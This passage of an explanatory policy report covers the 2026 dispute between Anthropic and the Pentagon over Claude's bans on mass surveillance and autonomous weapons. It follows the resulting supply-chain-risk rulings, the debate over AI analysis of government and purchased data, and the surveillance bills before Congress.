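Searching Section 702 data for one American's messages is hardly "mass" surveillance, though running thousands of such searches might be. The March terms again leave unclear whether a deliberate search is acceptable if it follows the rules the surveillance court approved. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA makes this question less pressing for now. OpenAI's 2025 ban on "unauthorized" monitoring would probably permit the same uses as its February terms, since both depend on what the law allows.

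### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together without much trouble before their dispute over these terms. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

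The San Francisco court reconstructed the negotiations from emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude could gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He described this as demanding an "approval role" in military operations.

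On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

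Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work and accepted that the military could choose another supplier. His main example of dangerous but legal surveillance was using AI to combine purchased records into a picture of anyone's life. An "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed this wherever the purchase was legal.

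The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies began to comply within hours, and DHS leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools. In early March, the Pentagon made two formal designations under different statutes. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

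### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The district court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The statute before it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

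The court concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The judge found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude and had kept negotiating a contract. Officials were also still discussing work with the company on Mythos, its newer model. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its own AI supplier.

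The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

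Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that the person doesn't need a bad motive, since what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic may have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion.

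Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which the statute lists alongside words such as "sabotage", to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the Act doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

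OpenAI's Pentagon contract is an example of the risk she warned about. OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards that can stop the Pentagon from using its models in prohibited ways, so it has more power to deny a function than Anthropic had over an installed copy of Claude. If motive is irrelevant, a future Secretary could apply the majority's definition to OpenAI too. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the Pentagon agreed to its safeguards, but the Pentagon had also agreed to Anthropic's original terms.

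The two courts' different readings of "supply chain risk" do not contradict each other, because the courts applied different definitions. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's reading of the narrower statute. The courts' conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile. Neither court decided whether AI surveillance of Americans is lawful or wise, because the cases were about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to help with it.

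On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain until a court or the Pentagon changes the D.C. designation.

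## The arguments for and against

People who want fewer restrictions argue that frontier models help agencies find threats in data they already lawfully hold. They add that the law already forbids the abuses critics fear, and that accountable officials should choose among the lawful uses. People who want strict limits reply that staff shortages have protected privacy as much as the law has, and that AI removes those shortages.

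### Finding threats in data agencies already hold

Agencies have missed warnings in their own files. On 5 January 2018, a caller told the FBI's public tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. FBI staff connected the call to an earlier tip, closed the matter and never told the local field office. Less than six weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. A language model could reread every closed tip overnight at little cost, and it might have flagged the one about Cruz. But FBI staff had read that tip, so the failure was in their judgment rather than a shortage of readers. The FBI also could have acted on the call without watching anyone else.

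There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 that language models have helped real investigations. Law-enforcement claims of success, like the former Border Patrol agent's 85% hit rate, mostly concern older tools and come without figures an outsider could check. Officials make bigger claims for Section 702. In November, the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA warned Congress that delaying its restoration would endanger lives, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government also says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on information from the programme. That figure shows how heavily analysts use the programme, but not how often they would have missed a threat without it.

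In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files, reported on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI had learned by other means, and better analysis by an AI model would not have fixed that.

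Six months later, the board viewed Section 702 much more favourably. It reviewed about 50 counterterrorism cases, and in roughly 30 of them the programme had supplied the first lead to an unknown plot or operative. Most of those 30 cases began with surveillance of a specific foreigner whom officials already had reason to suspect. In 2023 the board still considered the programme valuable, but its majority saw little evidence that the FBI's searches for information about Americans were valuable, and recommended requiring court approval for them.

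The board's findings therefore support using models to follow leads from a known suspect, but give little support to searching everyone's records for suspects. Both programmes predate capable language models, which might find patterns that older software missed. But because plotters are rare, a bulk search would still flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

### Whether the law already forbids the abuses

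Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* that the department has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, called the suspicion "crazy" and said the Pentagon is "not the FBI" or DHS, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

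The law professor Michael Dorf raised a puzzle about this position in *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026). If mass surveillance is unlawful, a contract for "any lawful purpose" already excludes it, so why fight over a clause that explicitly excludes it?

Officials may have objected to a company setting any limits at all. Or the two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. In the interview excerpted by New Savanna, Ezra Klein said that the talks collapsed when Michael asked Anthropic to delete a clause against using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk, and Ball agreed. If they are right, Parnell could be sincere and Anthropic could still have good reason to refuse, because the Pentagon doesn't count the analysis of purchased data as surveillance.

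Michael's reassurance also covers only his own department. The FBI and DHS, the agencies he said people should worry about, can buy data under the same gaps in the law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

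### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't reasonably expect both to become embedded in military systems and to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Hegseth said in January that the department would judge models partly on whether they came "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

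Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argues that it is undemocratic for vendors to restrict how the government uses their products. Even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the rule is in a vendor's contract, the vendor's unelected executives get a say in those decisions.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replies that Luckey uses "democracy" to mean two different things. He argues that elected leaders should control the military, but that this doesn't oblige a private company to do whatever they ask. In his view, a state that crushes people for declining its offers is acting like China or North Korea. Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found a more accommodating supplier. He adds that a far-sighted secretary might welcome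 limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

Wiblin's reply is a good answer to the supply chain designation but a weaker one to Thayer, who already accepts that companies may refuse to work with the government. They disagree over whether a company may keep working with the government and keep its conditions. The Pentagon's record supports Wiblin on this point, since it accepted Anthropic's bans in 2025 and later accepted restrictions from OpenAI. The argument from accountability also has a gap, because voters can't hold officials accountable for surveillance that the officials keep secret.

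Both sides can find some support in polls. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans preferred, by almost two to one, letting AI companies limit how the military uses their products over giving the military unrestricted use. That question covered military use in general. EFF (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey that asked about personal data. Pew surveyed 5,101 adults in May 2023, using a panel it recruits by random sampling, and found that 71% were concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them. Among those who had heard of AI, 70% had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. Pew didn't ask about AI surveillance specifically, and its survey predates the dispute, but people who distrust both the government and companies would probably not want either to set the rules alone.

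### Scarce staff and partial enforcement

During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a domestic intelligence programme that monitored and infiltrated civil-rights groups, anti-war demonstrations and women's liberation groups. According to Just Security, it used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the price assumed earlier, a model could read a short novel's worth of records on each of 100,000 people for about $5,000 in total, but it couldn't infiltrate meetings as agents could.

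Dean Ball thinks the cost of having analysts watch people has protected most of them. In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball says the government would once have found it too expensive to assign an analyst to track his family's movements, given how little intelligence it would gain. AI brings that cost close to zero without any change in the law.

A defender of the agencies could reply that their limited capacity to read the data they collect is a crude safeguard, since it protects terrorists as well as everyone else and nobody chose it as a privacy policy. That is true, but it is a reason to design a better safeguard before this one disappears. Congress wrote much of surveillance law when reading the data was expensive, so it had less reason to regulate what agencies did with data after collecting it.

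Ball also worries that AI would let the government enforce laws uniformly. Congress has passed many broad statutes, and he thinks people can live with them only because the government enforces them unevenly. Someone who tutors for cash and never reports the income is unlikely to hear from the tax authorities today. A model with access to bank records and messages could find most such tutors.

It is fair to object that Congress should repeal any law people can't tolerate when officials fully enforce it. Partial enforcement isn't very fair either, since officials decide who gets caught. But easier detection would probably make that unfairness worse. The government would still have a limited number of prosecutors and judges, so officials who could find an offence by almost anyone would have to choose whom to charge, and they could pick a critic first and then look for an offence.

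A 2025 presidential memorandum shows how that might happen. According to Just Security, it calls for investigations under the Foreign Agents Registration Act into organisations and funders that support supposedly anti-fascist views, among which it counts anti-American and anti-Christian views. But the administration has generally cut back enforcement of the Act.

### Speech, and who defines "lawful"

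People may also censor themselves when they think the government is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that DHS had used to monitor social media. After Snowden's leaks about the NSA began in June 2013, views fell by between 20% and 30%, depending on how Penney measured the drop. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same fall.

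Penney's study is decent evidence that publicity about surveillance changes what people read. It is weaker evidence about speech. The unions' claim that citizens have stopped speaking out online would be more direct evidence of that, if a court upheld it. Penney also couldn't randomly assign readers to hear about the NSA, so a change in the news might explain part of the drop in reading. An agency could point out that people don't react to surveillance they don't know about, but that is hardly a defence, because secrecy would also stop them from objecting to it.

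Even an agency that follows the law has considerable freedom to interpret it. On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. According to Just Security, the replacement requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy law but does not specify how. A fuller framework was due in September. The separate 2024 framework on commercial data lets each agency decide whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, and which safeguards to apply if it does.

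Courts and Congress can overrule the executive. The Supreme Court did so in *Chatrie*, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, though only after Snowden's leaks.

### Targeted, warranted and audited use

Most of these objections are to bulk analysis and have little force against a detective who has a warrant for one suspect's phone and uses a model to read the 40,000 messages on it. In that case, a judge has found probable cause and set the scope of the search. The model might intrude less than a human reader would, since it could pick out the messages about a robbery without the detective reading about the suspect's marriage. Software can also log every question and answer, which would give an auditor a better record than an officer's memory of looking through a file.

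Requiring a warrant could keep the government from finding a future plotter who would show up only in a bulk search, because a judge can't approve a search for a suspect nobody has identified. The oversight board's findings suggest that such cases would be rare, at least for Americans' phone records, but don't rule them out.

Audits also need independent auditors, because a log is of little use if only the agency that made it can read it. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. A year later, DHS had left most of the risk-management fields in its AI inventory empty.

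Congress and the surveillance court wrote the safeguards on foreign-intelligence data for older software, and Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models erode them. For example, the Section 702 rules restrict searches that use an American's name or email address. An analyst could instead ask a model to summarise everyone a foreign target seems to trust, and receive Americans' messages without typing an American's name. It isn't clear that the rules would treat this as a search for an American.

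### Allies with different aims

Anthropic's supporters agree that the Pentagon shouldn't have punished it, but they disagree about who should limit surveillance. In *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball defends the company mainly on grounds of private property. He points out that military contracts often restrict how the Pentagon can use a product, for example by naming countries where it may not use a telecommunications system. He argues that if the government can threaten to destroy a company for refusing its terms, it could use the same threat to demand everyone's search history from Google.

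Yet to Ball, Anthropic's bans feel like policy, unlike a warranty that says how high a jet can safely fly. He thinks the military probably shouldn't accept such terms and companies probably shouldn't propose them. The normal way to make policy is to pass a law, but he thinks Congress has become so slow that people who want results use other means. He also warns against equating democratic control of AI with government control. He wants AI to stay in private hands, much as he would want banks to, because a government that owned every bank could watch and block every purchase.

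The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court and welcomed the San Francisco ruling. But EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to a few powerful people deciding the public's privacy in closed contract talks. It blames Congress for leaving Americans dependent on "the whims of private companies". EFF considers it reasonable for companies to insist on their own limits until Congress acts. *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, by American Civil Liberties Union lawyers Gorski and Toomey, also calls for legislation. Amodei wants legislation too, and told an interviewer he believes "it is Congress's job".

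These differences would matter if the dispute ended. If Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a new contract with strong privacy terms, that would resolve most of Ball's complaint about property, but EFF would still object that a later contract could remove the terms. If Congress instead passed a law allowing agencies to analyse purchased data, Thayer would have the accountable decision he wants. EFF would oppose the law, and Ball would presumably still defend Anthropic's right not to sell.

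### The rules before Congress

The broadest proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced on 12 March 2026. It would renew Section 702 for four years, but agencies would need a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers and another to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702, with exceptions for emergencies. Federal law enforcement would also need a warrant for location, web-browsing and chatbot records, according to *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, 2026). The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee and was still pending in July. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

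Requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data would address Amodei's main example of legal but dangerous surveillance and satisfy much of what EFF and the ACLU want. The idea also has conservative support. *Davidson Introduces Sweeping FISA Reform Bill*, from Representative Warren Davidson's office, quotes Bob Goodlatte, a former Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, as saying the bill keeps the powers needed against foreign threats. Officials could object that advertisers and foreign governments would still be able to buy the data. That is a reason to restrict those buyers too, but advertisers, unlike the government, can't arrest people. The House passed a narrower bill on purchases in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

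Officials find it harder to accept a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, because they often search early in an investigation, before they have probable cause. But the number of searches has become more manageable. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI counted 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. That last figure is about 20 a day, some of which the emergency exception would cover. Searches rose 34% from 2024 to 2025, though the government's annual report says they "slightly increased".

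EFF would rather let Section 702 lapse than renew it without this warrant. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups urged Congress not to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Baratta reports that Representative Jim Himes, one of the senior Democrats pressing for an early renewal, expects "a very different 702" once his party controls both chambers in January.

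Neither warrant would limit what a model does with data an agency already holds lawfully. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would, but it covers only the Pentagon, not ICE or the FBI. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it forbids using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", or solely because of activities the First Amendment protects. The Pentagon couldn't use a model to list everyone at a protest, for example. But the legal basis doesn't have to be a warrant, so the Pentagon's own lawyers might be able to supply it.

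Slotkin's bill should be easier for the other side to accept. The Pentagon says it already complies with the limits, and elected legislators would set them, which answers Thayer's complaint about vendors. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the bill in its version of the defence bill in June. But *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's AI provisions largely follow language from two other senators, so Slotkin's surveillance clause may have changed. The House has passed its own version, and negotiators hadn't settled the final text as of 18 November. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would require senior officials to approve high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress, according to NOTUS. She introduced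 it in June, and it went to the same committee.

Public reporting would be the easiest rule for agencies to accept, since it wouldn't stop any search. It would help supporters of audited use but wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to bulk analysis itself. The Wyden–Lee bill would expand reporting under FISA. A separate bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Transparency Act, would require law enforcement to tell people about subpoenas and court-ordered surveillance of their electronic data, according to FedScoop. It has no obvious effect on data purchases, which need neither a subpoena nor a court order. The Senate Intelligence Committee has also approved measures on the transparency of spy agencies' AI use as part of the 2027 intelligence bill, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office.
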